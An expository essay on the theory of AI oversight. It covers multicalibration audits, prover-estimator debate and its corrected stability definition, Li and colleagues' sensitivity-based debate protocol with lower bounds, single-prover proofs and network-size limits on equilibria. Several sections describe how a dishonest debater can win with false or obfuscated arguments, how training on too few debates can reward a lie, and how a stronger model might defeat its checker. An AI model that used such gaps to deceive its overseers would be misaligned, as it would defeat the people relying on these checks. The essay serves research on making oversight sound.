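An auditor who can't calculate the true probabilities has to estimate a predictor's errors from examples with known outcomes. Learning a predictor with calibration error ε takes about 1/ε² examples, because it is enough to estimate the overall average and forecast it for everyone. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors. For an error of 0.01, this is a million examples instead of 10,000. The original 2017 multicalibration algorithm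 needs about 1/ε⁷, or 100 trillion.

The extra factor appears only if the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks, though slow growth is enough. If the number of groups is fixed, about 1/ε² examples are again enough, because one can estimate the average separately for each combination of groups, as in the four rows of the hospital table. In an oversight game, each example would be a question whose answer somebody has established, so a million of them could be very expensive.

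These figures assume that the learner can go through the groups one by one, which is impossible if the groups are, for example, everything a small decision tree can describe. Okoroafor therefore studies learners that can only call a search program, which takes weighted examples and returns the group that fits them best. Such a learner needs about *d*/ε³ examples, where *d* measures how rich the class of groups is. A learner that can list the groups needs about 1/ε³ + *d*/ε². With ε = 0.01 and *d* = 10,000, the learner that relies on the search program needs about 10 billion examples, and the one that can list the groups needs about 100 million. Okoroafor proves that for classes of roughly this richness, no learner that makes a reasonable number of calls to the search program can do much better.

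Finding a group on which the forecasts fail can be a hard learning problem. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) explains that multicalibration is possible exactly when agnostic learning is possible. Agnostic learning means finding nearly the best rule in a class when no rule fits the data perfectly. The paper also gives evidence that multiaccuracy alone requires less. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) reports that auditing forecasts over more than two outcomes is computationally hard for some expressive classes of checkers, even if the auditor may use evidence from outside the class.

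*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) considers how much a decision-maker could gain by adjusting forecasts with a rule from a given class. If the class contains every Lipschitz rule, meaning every rule whose output changes only slightly when the forecast changes slightly, no finite number of examples is enough to audit the forecasts.

Okoroafor shows that, for some classes of groups, measuring the multicalibration error of an existing predictor is harder than training a new multicalibrated one. To measure the error, an auditor must find the single group with the largest total error across all forecast values. The forecasts for that group may be too high at some values and too low at others, and the obvious method tries every combination of the two. With 20 forecast values, this takes about a million calls to the search program. Okoroafor proves that no method is efficient for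 every class, even if the search program is fast, unless all NP problems have fast randomised algorithms.

An auditor can measure the swap error instead, which allows a different group for each forecast value. The auditor can then check each value separately, and 20 values take only 40 calls, although the audit may need more examples. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary one, so a low estimate is good evidence that the predictor is multicalibrated. A high estimate is inconclusive, because the ordinary error may still be small.

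## Prover-estimator debate

When Bob can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, he may still be able to give forecasts that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to change the rules of recursive debate. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then chooses which sub-claim to debate next. To earn a reward there, she must say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, which she can't do reliably if she doesn't know where the flaw is.

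The main theorem of the first preprint (2025) was wrong because of the way it defined a stable argument. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

### How a debate runs

Suppose the question is whether most of 12 trials found that a drug works. Eight of them did, so the answer is yes. Alice states her answer, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small payment if it matches her answer. She also says whether his probability is too high, too low or about right. Each round then goes as follows:

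1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* sub-claims, such as "trial 7 found that the drug works". A fixed rule determines how the sub-claims settle the current claim. Here the rule is a majority.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
3. A random draw picks one combination according to these probabilities, and the rule turns it into a verdict of 1 or 0 on the current claim. Alice's reward is the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability if she called that probability too low, and the reverse if she called it too high. Bob loses whatever she gains. On average, she gains only if Bob has contradicted himself in the direction she named.
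4. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. This sub-claim becomes the current claim, and the stakes grow by a factor ρ.

After *d* splits, the judge settles the remaining claim directly, and Alice's reward depends on how far Bob's probability was from the judge's answer. If the judge needs evidence from Alice, it comes from a copy of her that has not seen the debate, so she can't adapt the evidence to the debate. The stakes in this last step are 1, which makes the reward for the initial answer only 1/ρ^(*d*+1).

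### Stability and the corrected definition

The factor ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most *e* in Bob's probabilities for the sub-claims change the implied probability of the main claim by at most ρ × *e*.

In the drug example, Bob has to cast doubt on two of the eight positive trials at once, because six out of 12 is not a majority. He can group the eight trials into four pairs and give each pair a 5% chance that both its trials are really negative, with at most one pair wrong at a time. His probability for each trial is then off by only 5 percentage points, but his probability for the majority is off by 20. He can't do better, so ρ is 4. It would also be 4 for 1,200 trials with 800 positive, or for any other large set in which two thirds support the claim.

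Arguments that need every sub-claim to be true are more fragile because one error overturns them. Bob can therefore spread small errors over all *q* sub-claims and let exactly one fail at a time, in which case ρ equals *q*.

Bob's 5% is a marginal probability, the overall chance that a given trial is negative. The first preprint instead limited the errors in Bob's conditional probabilities, the chance that a trial is negative given the outcomes drawn for the trials before it. In Bob's forecast, if the first trial of a pair comes out negative, the second is certain to be negative too. That conditional error is very large, so the old definition did not count this forecast as a small change. With every conditional error limited to 5 points, Bob could shift the majority by less than 6 points.

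However, Alice can exploit the enormous error only if the first trial of the pair comes out negative in the draw, which happens 5% of the time. On average, she gains no more from it than she would from a 5-point error in every debate. The old definition therefore made arguments look sturdier than they were.

### Why an honest Alice wins

To win honestly, Alice needs an argument that is provable as well as stable. An argument is provable if some strategy in her class correctly answers the original question and every sub-claim in the argument. She must be able to answer any part of the argument that comes up, but she doesn't need to write out the whole argument.

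Suppose a judge can check each of the 12 trials directly, so the debate has only one split. Multiplying all payments by 16 makes the stakes 1 for the initial answer, 4 for the consistency check and 16 for the last step. The table shows what an honest Alice earns on average.

| Bob's forecasts | Initial answer | Consistency check | Last step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth throughout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
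| 80% for the majority, 95% for each positive trial | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 80% for the majority, then the truth about each trial | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 |

Bob gains 0.2 by understating the probability of a majority, but he then loses 0.8 whichever way he answers about the trials. If he gives their true probabilities, he contradicts himself. If he adjusts them to fit his false estimate, Alice picks a trial whose probability is 5 points off, and the judge exposes the error. Spreading the error over the trials shrinks it by at most a factor of four, while the stakes are four times larger.

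The same reasoning works for any number of splits. A lie of size *e* about the main claim reduces Bob's losses by *e* at the initial stakes but eventually increases them by at least ρ × *e*. Bob therefore does best by telling the truth, and an honest Alice with a provable and stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average. This completeness guarantee holds against any Bob, however much computation he uses.

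### One hidden flaw

Now suppose that Alice uses the obfuscated argument that a composite number is prime. She claims that none of the ten intervals contains a factor, but exactly one does, and neither player knows which.

Bob runs the fast test and gives the main claim a probability of zero. He then forecasts that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor, with each equally likely, so he gives each of Alice's sub-claims a 90% probability. These forecasts are consistent with his zero for the main claim, because one sub-claim is false in every combination he considers possible. If he had treated the intervals as independent, the chance that all ten were free of factors would have been 0.9^10, or about 35%, and Alice could have collected a reward for the contradiction. This is why he has to give probabilities for whole combinations.

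Alice picks an interval and says that Bob's 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right, but Bob is off by only 10 points. The other time, the interval contains the factor, and he is off by 90 points in the other direction. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. Saying "too high" also gains her nothing on average. If she splits the interval into ten again, Bob gives each smaller one a 99% probability, and her average gain is still zero.

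The protocol has a similar effect on bad code. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) consider a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. Bob can assign low probabilities to the author's claims about the function, and the author has no reliable way to show that any particular probability is too low. To win, the author needs code with enough good tests that it is still likely to work even if Bob doubts each test.

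### Soundness and equilibrium

Soundness extends this result to every dishonest strategy. For any fixed Alice, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff below

P/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where P is the share of questions that she answers correctly and η is an allowance that Bob can make as small as he likes by using a larger circuit. Her argument doesn't have to be stable or provable for this to hold.

The proof gives Bob forecasts that pass every test Alice's strategy could carry out, up to a small tolerance. In each round, her reward depends on a difference between his new forecasts and his previous one. If she can't tell either from the truth, she can't predict how they differ, so she gains at most about twice the tolerance. The rest of her reward is for her initial answer. Since she can't tell Bob's first forecast from the truth either, her answer matches his random draw about as often as it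 matches the correct answer.

Together, the two guarantees ensure that Alice is rewarded for honesty when she commits to a strategy first and Bob replies. An honest Alice earns about 1/ρ^(*d*+1), and each percentage point of wrong answers reduces her reward by about 1% of that amount. The corollary about Stackelberg equilibria allows each of four quantities to be up to 1% of the honest reward: the losses from unprovable arguments, the losses from unstable arguments, the allowance η, and the players' imprecision in choosing their strategies. Within these limits, Alice answers less than 5% of questions wrongly in every such equilibrium.

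Only a small fraction of questions can have unprovable or unstable arguments. With ρ = 4 and five splits, an honest Alice earns 1/4,096 on a normal question but might lose about 1 when the argument is unprovable or unstable, so one such question could cancel her earnings from thousands of others.

These guarantees hold only on average, so Alice can still win a particular debate with a false claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the payoff as imperfectly correlated with correctness, whereas a later protocol by Li and colleagues makes honesty the dominant strategy on each question.

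### What "comparable effort" means

The abstract of the paper promises that the honest debater needs "computational efficiency comparable to their opponent". In the soundness proof, Bob's circuit has size

O(*q* 2^(3*q*) *n* *d*² / η²),

where *n* is the length of the question. Bob no longer has to factor a 617-digit number, but his circuit can still be huge.

The exponential factor arises because Bob keeps a probability for each of the 2^*q* combinations of answers. Correcting these probabilities until they pass Alice's tests contributes a factor of 2^(2*q*), and writing out the full list contributes another 2^*q*. The value of *q* 2^(3*q*) is 128 for two sub-claims, 163,840 for five, and more than 800 billion for the 12 drug trials. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore keep *q* fixed as the questions get longer.

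The other large factor is 1/η². If η were as large as the honest reward 1/ρ^(*d*+1), the soundness bound would allow an Alice who is always wrong to earn as much as an honest one. For the 5% error rate above, η must be a hundredth of that reward. In an argument where each claim depends on a majority of five sub-claims, four of them true, ρ is 2. With five splits and a question of 1,000 bits, the honest reward is 1/64 and η is 1/6,400. Bob's circuit size is then about 1.7 × 10^17, leaving out constant factors. Each further split multiplies the 1/η² factor by four.

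"Comparable" is accurate in the complexity-theoretic sense, since the size is polynomial in *n* when *q* and ρ are fixed and *d* grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*, but it would be misleading as a description of the computing power needed in practice. The formula is only an upper bound, however, and a trained neural network may produce good enough probabilities with far less computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how small Bob's circuit could be.

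### The number of debates that training needs

The average rewards for right and wrong answers differ by about 1/ρ^(*d*+1), while the last step of the game can be worth up to 1. Training therefore needs about ρ^*d* debates to get a useful signal.

In recursive debate, a critic who picks sub-claims at random needs about *q*^*d* debates to reach a single hidden flaw, where *q* is the number of sub-claims per claim and *d* is the number of splits. If every claim depends on 12 sub-claims and two thirds of them support it, five splits lead to 12^5 = 248,832 possible endpoints, but ρ^*d* is only 1,024. If every claim needs all its sub-claims, ρ equals *q*, so ρ^*d* is no smaller than *q*^*d*.

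In the prime example, each claim needs all ten of its sub-claims, so ρ is 10, and after six splits a single candidate factor is left. An honest answer of "composite" earns 1/10^7. If Alice instead claims that the number is prime and always says that Bob's probabilities for her sub-claims are too low, she earns 60 times as much in about 89% of debates. Occasional larger losses, including one of almost 1 that occurs once in a million debates, bring her average down to zero. The loss of almost 1 would probably not occur in a few thousand debates, so training on that many could easily reward the lie.

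Even ρ^*d* debates may be too few if the rewards vary a lot for other reasons, such as noisy judgements. The number needed to tell two averages apart then grows as the inverse square of their difference. With ρ = 4 and five splits, that would be about 17 million debates instead of about a thousand.

### Objections

Beth Barnes, whose experiments with human debaters had turned up obfuscated arguments, praised the theory but thought it should not much change anyone's view of the problem. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, she wrote that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but then true arguments that are fragile also lose, as they do in prover-estimator debate.

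Irving agreed, and said he hoped to see more experiments with people and datasets designed to reveal obfuscation. Jacob Pfau replied that the result should still matter to the many people who had not realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Both points seem right. The protocol protects the judge from a kind of argument that defeated earlier recursive debates, but it gives an honest expert no new way to defend a fragile argument. The 2026 definition admits arguments in which every step must be correct, which the first version excluded, but the reward for honesty in these arguments shrinks in proportion to the number of steps.

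Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both players have the same heuristics, as they would if they were copies of one model, and that Bob should be able to look at Alice's reasoning or her context. In the theorem, he can call her strategy to find out which sub-claims she would avoid. Irving accepts that if Alice is a much stronger model that Bob can't call, she may be able to make arguments he has no defence against. Under the protocol, then, Bob doesn't need more computation than Alice could use, but he still needs access to what she knows.

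The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* criticises a different part of the first preprint. That version proposed making arguments stable by replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. If each piece is wrong 1% of the time, the majority of 11 independent pieces is wrong less than once in a billion cases. But if a shared blind spot makes all the pieces wrong in the same cases, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, however many pieces Alice adds. Checking the pieces one by one would not reveal this. By the post's calculation, a correlation of only 0.01 between errors makes any amount of evidence worth at most 100 independent pieces.

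This criticism is correct, but it doesn't affect the revised theorem, because the new proof doesn't need the majority vote. The first preprint relied on the vote to halve errors from the sub-claims to the main claim. But under the new definition, Bob may correlate his errors as he likes, so he can always let all the relevant sub-claims fail together, and ρ can't be less than 1.

Whoever chooses the rule that links the sub-claims to the main claim can still have blind spots. If all eight positive drug trials used the same faulty blood test, "most trials found that the drug works" would still be true and stable, even though the drug might not work.

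### An attempt to train the protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice, so that Alice always learns against an opponent playing close to its best reply. Guan and Hou followed this advice in *When Debate Fails* (2026), which reports what they describe as the first complete experiment with the protocol.

Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate was about whether a proposed answer was correct. The prover and the estimator started as copies of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and two stronger language models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, played the judge. They trained the estimator in each of up to 100 iterations to minimise the squared error of its probabilities. They updated the prover every fifth iteration by reinforcement learning, with a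 penalty for moving away from the original model.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without clearly improving, and its squared error fluctuated widely. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

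In their abstract, Guan and Hou describe this as convergence to degenerate strategies, including ones that exploit the estimator's weaknesses. The measurements don't support that description very well, because the prover barely changed and so had not learned to exploit anything. Guan and Hou also say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved in much the same way.

The experiment met few of the theorem's conditions:

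| Condition | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| Both players have similar knowledge | Met at the start, since they were copies of one model |
| Bob plays a best reply to Alice | Right order of updates, but the estimator did not become well calibrated |
| Alice can answer every sub-claim | Not shown, and unlikely for such small models on long passages |
| Alice's arguments are stable | Not met, since sub-claims drifted away from the main claim |
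| The judge's answers are reliable | Doubtful, since rewards were noisy despite a majority vote over repeated checks |
| The game is zero-sum | Not met, since the estimator was trained on squared error instead of the prover's losses |

Guan and Hou are clearly right that their results do not refute the theory. They also call the failures structural rather than a result of small scale, but they list small models and shallow debates among their limitations. They built no test with hidden flaws, so the experiment can't show whether the protocol discourages obfuscation. It does show that the right rewards are not enough to make small models learn the game, and that a useful test would need a well-calibrated estimator and a prover that argues coherently before the two start training against each other.

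## How sensitivity to errors sets the cost of checking an argument

In prover-estimator debate, Bob must produce probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, and the proof constructs his strategy from hers. Li and colleagues give him an easier task. He works out which sub-claims Alice would have to get wrong to change the result, and picks one at random for further debate. His chance of finding an error then depends on how sensitive the argument is to errors.

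### Where a false claim has to hide

Suppose Alice claims that most of nine published papers support a method, and says that seven do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most four papers support it, so she is wrong about at least three of the seven. If Bob checks one of the seven at random, he has at least a 3/7 chance of finding an error. If Alice had counted only five supporting papers, a single error could make her claim false, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 1/5. If her argument needed all nine papers, his chance could be as low as 1/9.

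Fractional block sensitivity extends this reasoning to any rule for combining sub-claims. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims such that reversing Alice's answers to all of them reverses the result. Each sensitive block *B* gets a weight *w*(*B*) of at least zero, and the fractional block sensitivity is the solution of a linear program:

maximise the sum of all *w*(*B*), where for each sub-claim, the blocks that contain it have a total weight of at most 1.

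With seven papers claimed to be supportive, the smallest sensitive blocks are the 35 sets of three papers. Each paper is in 15 of these blocks, so each block can have a weight of 1/15, and the total weight is 35/15, or 7/3.

The weights are fractions because blocks can overlap. Ordinary block sensitivity counts only blocks with no sub-claims in common, and it can be far too low. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013), by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, contains an example, shown here for ten people. Alice claims, for each of the 45 possible pairs, that the two people have never met. The result changes only if one person has met all nine others and no other pair has met. This gives ten sensitive blocks, one for each person. Any two blocks share a pair, so the ordinary block sensitivity is 1, as if Bob could find an error at the first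 attempt. But each pair is in only two blocks, so every block can have a weight of 1/2. The fractional block sensitivity is therefore 5, which matches Bob's real chance of finding an error at the first attempt, 9/45 or 1/5.

The linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. It gives a weight *t* of at least zero to each sub-claim instead of each block:

minimise the sum of all *t*, where the sub-claims in each sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1.

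In the example, each of the seven papers gets a weight of 1/3 and the other two get zero, so the total is again 7/3. Bob picks each sub-claim to check with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.

Fractional block sensitivity equals the stability ρ of prover-estimator debate, which limits how much errors in the sub-claims can grow.

### The protocol

Everyone first agrees on a limit for ρ and on a rule for combining sub-claims. Alice states her answer to the main question, and each round then goes as follows:

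1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* sub-claims and answers each one. She loses if the rule, applied to these answers, doesn't give the answer she is defending.
2. Bob solves the dual program. Alice loses if her argument's sensitivity is above the limit.
3. Otherwise, Bob uses the dual weights to pick a sub-claim, which becomes the current claim.

After *d* splits, the judge answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer is the same.

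Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong but passes both checks. She must have answered at least one sub-claim wrongly, because correct answers would have given the correct result. Correcting all her wrong answers would reverse the result, so they form a sensitive block. The dual weights in this block add up to at least 1, and all the dual weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice must then defend that wrong answer in the next round. After *d* rounds, the judge catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*.

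An honest Alice never loses, so the judge can reject her answer after a single loss. The table shows how many debates this takes with four splits, each into nine sub-claims.

| Rule at each split | ρ | ρ^4 | Debates for a 99% chance of catching a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, seven claimed true | 7/3 | About 30 | 135 |
| Majority, five claimed true | 5 | 625 | 2,876 |
| All nine must hold | 9 | 6,561 | About 30,200 |

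The full tree has 6,561 endpoints. When seven of nine are claimed true, the judge answers 135 questions, about 2% of the number of endpoints. If all nine must hold, checking every endpoint would take less work than running the debates.

A lower limit on ρ reduces the work of checking but excludes more true claims. With a limit of 3, Alice must claim that at least six of the nine papers are supportive. If only five are, she loses unless she can find an argument less sensitive to errors.

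Bob himself does little computation. For nine sub-claims, the dual program has at most 511 constraints, one for each possible block. The bound on Bob's circuit in prover-estimator debate includes a factor that depends on the number of sub-claims, and for nine that factor would be about 1.2 billion.

### Why honesty is now a dominant strategy

Bob needs only the agreed rule and Alice's latest answers, so the same strategy works against every Alice, even if she is a much stronger model that knows exactly where the flaw is. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas the earlier Stackelberg guarantee was an average over many questions.

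Honesty is a dominant strategy for Alice if she can answer every sub-claim and keep her argument below the limit, because an honest Alice then wins whatever Bob does. If she answers wrongly, an honest Bob catches her almost every time, provided they repeat the debate often enough.

Bob needs the repetition because, in a single debate with seven of nine claimed true, his guaranteed chance of catching a false claim is only about 1 in 30. If he knew where the errors were, he could go straight to them and do much better.

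Bob doesn't have to be an AI system for the guarantee to hold, since ordinary software could solve the dual program and make the random choice. The harder requirement is that a person must be able to see that each split is valid, meaning that correct answers to the sub-claims would settle the claim. Li and colleagues assume this check is easy, and they let the rule reject correct splits that are hard to verify.

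### Why no protocol can do much better

If human judgement is treated as a black box, the number of questions a reliable protocol needs grows as ρ^*d*. Li and colleagues prove this by combining an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker, which sees the whole tree of sub-claims, may talk to Alice, and can use earlier answers to choose its next question. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* questions to be right with probability 1 − ε whatever the judgements are. For 99% reliability, the minimum is 30 questions in the first case in the table, 613 in the second and 6,430 in the third.

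The aim of the proof is to change the judgements in a way that the checker will probably miss. The first step is to assume that the main claim is true. The checker then has some probability of asking each question at the bottom of the tree. If it asks at most *m* questions, these probabilities add up to at most *m*.

However the checker divides its attention among seven supporting papers, some group of three gets at most 3/7 of it. More generally, some sensitive block always gets at most 1/ρ of the attention. The same argument applies within each sub-claim in that block, giving a smaller block that gets at most 1/ρ of that sub-claim's attention, and so on down the tree. With seven of nine true at every split, this selects 3^4 = 81 of the 7^4 = 2,401 bottom questions that support the main claim. Together, these 81 get at most 81/2,401 = 1/ρ^4 of the attention.

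Reversing the judgements on these 81 questions makes the main claim false. The checker can notice the change only by asking one of them, which happens with probability at most *m*/ρ^4. If *m* is much smaller than 30, the checker will usually give the same verdict in both cases, so it can't be reliable in both.

Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan's work on combining functions already gives the same growth for trees whose bottom questions are independent. Li and colleagues' version adds an explicit limit on how well a checker can tell the two cases apart.

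The lower bound depends on several assumptions:

- The bottom questions are all different. If an argument needs nine sub-claims but all nine ask the same question, one answer settles it. Real arguments often reuse evidence, so they may be cheaper to check than the bound suggests.
- The tree is fixed. Another argument for the same claim, based on different evidence, may be less sensitive.
- Alice may use any strategy, however much computation it takes. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could exploit limits on her computation.
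- The checker can learn about human judgement only by asking questions.

The bound also counts Bob's questions together with the judge's, where Bob's questions represent his predictions of what a person would say. If Alice writes out the whole argument, the judge needs to ask only one question, but the players must work through the entire tree. Similarly, if Bob can predict the judge's answers, he could check the ends of all 135 debates himself and call the judge only when he finds an error.

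### Long chains of steps

Beth Barnes had objected that prover-estimator debate rejects true arguments if they are fragile. The lower bound shows that changing the rules of debate can't make such arguments checkable with little computation as long as judgement is a black box. For example, a proof of about a million steps splits into halves 20 times, and each split needs both halves to be correct, so ρ is 2 and ρ^*d* is about a million.

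Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a proof-checking program, and to debate only the less precise ones. This would work well if fragile arguments were always mathematical and arguments from human judgement were always robust, which the researchers describe as an optimistic hope. Many arguments probably fit neither description. For example, a contract may be acceptable only if all 200 of its clauses are, and Lean can't judge whether a clause is fair. Someone must also confirm that a formal statement means the same as the original claim.

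### Proofs from a single prover

The other approach is to assume some structure in the computation or the judgement. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study oracle circuits, in which some gates put questions to an oracle. They want a single prover to convince a judge who asks few questions. They cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that this is impossible for oracle circuits in general, because the result may depend on every answer being right. Chen and colleagues therefore consider two special cases.

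In the first case, the circuit is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The simplest version works against provers with limited computation:

1. The prover runs the circuit, records every question and answer, and sends a short fingerprint that commits it to this record.
2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output.
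3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to the oracle.

If ε is 1%, the judge asks 200 questions, whether the record has ten thousand entries or ten million. The output is still correct if no more than 1% of the answers are wrong. If more are wrong, the judge has at most about a 13% chance of missing every wrong one, and repeating the check reduces this chance.

This removes the need for a second debater but doesn't help with fragile arguments. Li and colleagues point out that an ε-robust circuit has a fractional block sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, so it could already be debated with little computation. Choosing entries uniformly can also be less efficient than using Bob's weights. In the tree where seven of the nine claims at each split are true, reversing 81 of the 6,561 endpoints can change the result. On average, a uniform choice hits one of these endpoints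 once in 81 attempts, while Bob hits one about once in 30. Chen and colleagues' method also requires knowing the whole circuit in advance, whereas debaters can split claims as they go.

In the second case, the judge asks the oracle only one question, even if the result depends on a million answers that must all be right. The oracle must be a low-degree polynomial over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. The prover commits to a polynomial *G* that encodes its questions and a polynomial *F* that encodes the answers, and proves that these answers lead to the claimed output. The judge picks a random point *u*, asks the prover for *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*), and checks with the oracle that *F*(*u*) is the right answer to *G*(*u*).

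One check is enough because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. If even one recorded answer is false, *F* differs from the correct polynomial almost everywhere. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 1,000 and a field of 2^128 elements, a false record has at most about a 3 in 10^30 chance of passing this check, unless the prover breaks the cryptography.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound, whose proof requires changing a few of the oracle's judgements while leaving the rest unchanged. That is impossible if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, because changing one judgement means changing almost all of them.

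It is hard to see how human judgement could have this structure, because *G*(*u*) is usually not one of the original questions and may not correspond to any question a person could understand. A database can be extended to such points by calculation, although the calculation generally uses every entry. Li and colleagues think extending human judgement this way would essentially require someone to "read the code" behind it, which they consider implausible. Chen and colleagues present their result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn, and leave open whether a broader class of such oracles would also allow efficient proofs.

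## Whether limited-size networks can represent equilibrium strategies

In Li and colleagues' protocol, ordinary software can play Bob, but an honest Alice still has to answer every sub-claim correctly. A useful guarantee therefore requires that a good strategy exists, that a network of realistic size can express it, and that training finds it. Game theory has established that such strategies exist for finite games. Theorists know much less about how large the network must be, and their theorems often require networks far larger than the opponents those networks face.

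### Short lists of strategies

An optimal mixed strategy may have to give a probability to every possible move. If two players each submit a statement of 1,000 bits without seeing the other's, there are 2^1000 probabilities, far too many to store. Lipton and Young (1994), in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that a short list does almost as well. Suppose that payoffs range from 0 to 1 and the opponent has *N* pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomness. A player can then come within ε of the optimal payoff by picking at random from a list of about

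ln *N* / (2ε²)

pure strategies. With *N* = 2^1000 and ε = 0.1, the list has about 35,000 statements and takes up less than 5 megabytes.

The proof draws the list at random:

1. Draw *k* statements from the optimal mixture.
2. Fix one statement by the opponent. The list's payoff against it is the average of *k* independent draws, each worth at least the value of the game on average. The chance that this average falls short by ε or more is at most e^(−2*k*ε²).
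3. If *k* is greater than ln *N* / (2ε²), this chance is below 1/*N*. The expected number of opposing statements against which the list falls short is then below 1.
4. That number is always whole, so for at least one list it must be zero.

The proof doesn't show how to find the list, because drawing from the optimal mixture requires already knowing that mixture. The list also grows quickly when small differences matter. In the prover-estimator example with five splits, Bob's allowance η was 1/6,400, and an ε that small would require a list of about 14 billion statements.

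The formula becomes useless if Bob reads Alice's statement before replying. Each of his pure strategies then specifies a reply to each of her 2^1000 possible statements, and the logarithm of the number of strategies is greater than 2^1000. Restricting Bob to networks of a fixed size reduces the number of strategies. A billion 16-bit parameters allow at most 2^(16 billion) different networks, so Alice would need a list of about 550 billion strategies.

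Lipton and Young also apply their theorem to a game between programs and questions, which shows how weak networks can be combined into a strong one. Suppose that for every probability distribution over 1,000-bit yes-or-no questions, some small network answers correctly with a probability of at least 60%. By the minimax theorem, some mixture of small networks is then right with a probability of at least 60% on every question. Sampling about 35,000 networks from this mixture can produce a group whose majority vote is right on all 2^1000 questions.

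If only a large circuit can answer every question, there is a fixed exam that all much smaller circuits fail. For questions of 1,000 bits, "much smaller" means at least 27,000 times smaller. If each of these smaller circuits can be described in *s* bits, an exam of 9*s* questions is long enough, and every one of them gets at least a sixth of the answers wrong. In principle, an overseer could use such an exam to show that Alice's network is too small to answer every sub-claim, but somebody would have to find the hard questions and know the answers.

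### Why one network may not be enough

In a debate where each player sees all the earlier messages, players with unlimited computation have an optimal fixed strategy, so they don't need mixtures of strategies. That fixed strategy may be too complicated for any network of the allowed size. A mixture of simpler networks might come close to it, but training usually produces a single network for each player.

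The order of commitment doesn't matter in zero-sum games because of the minimax theorem, which requires the set of strategies to be convex, meaning that the average of any two strategies in the set is also in the set. Sets of networks usually aren't convex. For example, a tiny network might output 1 if its input is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. Averaging the outputs of two such networks, with thresholds of 1 and 3, gives 1/2 for an input of 2, which no single network of this kind can output. Averaging their weights instead gives a network with a threshold of 2, which is a different function.

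Without convexity, who wins can depend on who commits first. In matching pennies, if each player must choose a network that always shows the same side, whoever chooses second wins. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) point out in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that similar games, such as rock-paper-scissors, can be turned into games between limited networks that have no equilibrium in which each player uses a single network.

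### Larger networks against smaller opponents

A larger network can avoid this problem by containing several smaller ones. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) builds on this idea.

1. They allow each player any average or random mixture of small networks. These sets are convex, so an equilibrium exists.
2. They show that a limited number of networks is enough to approximate it. The number grows in proportion to the parameters in each network and, apart from a logarithm, to 1/ε².
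3. They combine these networks into one. To average the outputs of *K* networks, a wide network runs them side by side. To play a random mixture, a network can take a random number between 0 and 1, divide that range into *K* intervals and let each interval activate a different small network.

A language model that had learned all the strategies could do something similar by letting its first randomly chosen word determine which one it follows.

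Limited-size networks can represent an approximate equilibrium if their opponents are restricted to much smaller networks. There is a pair of networks with *p* parameters each, such that neither loses by more than about ε to any opponent with roughly ε√*p* parameters, ignoring a constant and a logarithm. With ten billion parameters and ε = 0.1, the guarantee covers opponents with about 10,000 parameters. Making the networks a hundred times larger extends it only to opponents about ten times larger.

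The theorem gives no guarantee against an opponent of equal size, so it is little reassurance for a debate between two copies of the same model. It also covers only certain simple networks, including ones that turn a single random number into a move. However, debate does fit its main assumption, that the payoff from a mixture is the weighted average of the payoffs from its parts, because a probability of winning has this property.

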